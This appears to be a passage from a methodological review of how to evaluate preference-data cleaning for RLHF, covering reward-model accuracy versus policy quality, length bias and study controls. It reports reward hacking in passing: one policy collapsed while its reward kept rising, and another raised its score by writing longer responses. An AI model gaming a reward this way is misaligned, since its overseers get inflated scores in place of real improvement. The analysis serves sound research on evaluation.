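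*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising. RRM-32B often picked the right response for a bad reason, such as formatting. This happened in 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

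Across all the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38. Counting a verdict as correct only if the reasoning was also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. This higher correlation comes from a handful of models, most of them from one family, and a language model judged whether the reasoning was sound. Still, it suggests that cleaning should be judged partly by whether it removes misleading cues. Consistent with this, Melikidze and colleagues found that a high-scoring Skywork annotator produced worse policies.

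| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO, human votes | 0.77 on Arena votes, negative on RewardBench |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Low |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |

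Reward-model accuracy is therefore good evidence for best-of-N selection but weak evidence for reinforcement learning. A cleaning study that reports only a higher reward-model score does not show whether the policy would improve. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that tests built around individual users' preferences track policy quality better than general benchmarks, so the choice of test pairs may be part of the reason accuracy is weak evidence.

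### Response length

Win rates measure the policy directly, but they are easy to raise with longer responses, which LLM judges often prefer. Reward models readily learn the same preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a reward model trained on pure noise still ranked responses by length. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing more, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

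Length is a poor guide to correctness. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that judges responses by length alone. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, it picked the correct one 46% of the time overall and only 31% of the time on programming problems. Using human raters doesn't remove length bias, because length and formatting influence people too. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena votes for style, the link between accuracy on human preferences and policy success weakened slightly, while the link between accuracy on correctness tests and policy success did not change.

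The usual way to correct for a judge's length bias is a length-controlled win rate, as on AlpacaEval 2. This method estimates how much length influences the judge, then calculates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. But the correction can hide a real benefit of cleaning. In HH-RLHF, some wrong labels favor a short, evasive response over a full answer, so a policy trained on the corrected labels should write more. It is best to report the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average response length.

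### Controls for a convincing study

Four controls would rule out the main alternative explanations for a gain.

| Control | What it rules out | How often studies include it |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal of equally many pairs | A benefit from shorter training | Rarely |
| Several runs with different random seeds | A lucky run | Occasionally |
| The same responses throughout | A benefit from imitating better text | Sometimes, but often unclear |
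| A grader unrelated to the labeler | Shared preferences | Fairly often, at least for some results |

A comparison with random removal matters whenever a method drops pairs, because a random subset can train a policy about as well as the whole dataset. Flipping labels doesn't change the number of pairs, so the original dataset is a fair comparison.

Most cleaning studies report only one run per version, but the number needed to distinguish a gain from random variation depends on the gain's size. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, about eight runs per version are needed for a one-point difference to exceed twice its standard error.

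In PrefCleanBench, cleaning the data also changed the text that the policies learned to imitate. Using the same responses throughout avoids this problem. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains reward models on human critiques, isolates the effect of the reward model by giving every policy the same starting point, prompts, training settings and generation budget.

No published cleaning study appears to meet all four conditions, and cost does little to justify this. At the training times Yeh and Li report, eight runs each on the original data, the cleaned data and a random subset would take at most about 336 GPU hours, or roughly $1,400 at $4 per GPU hour.
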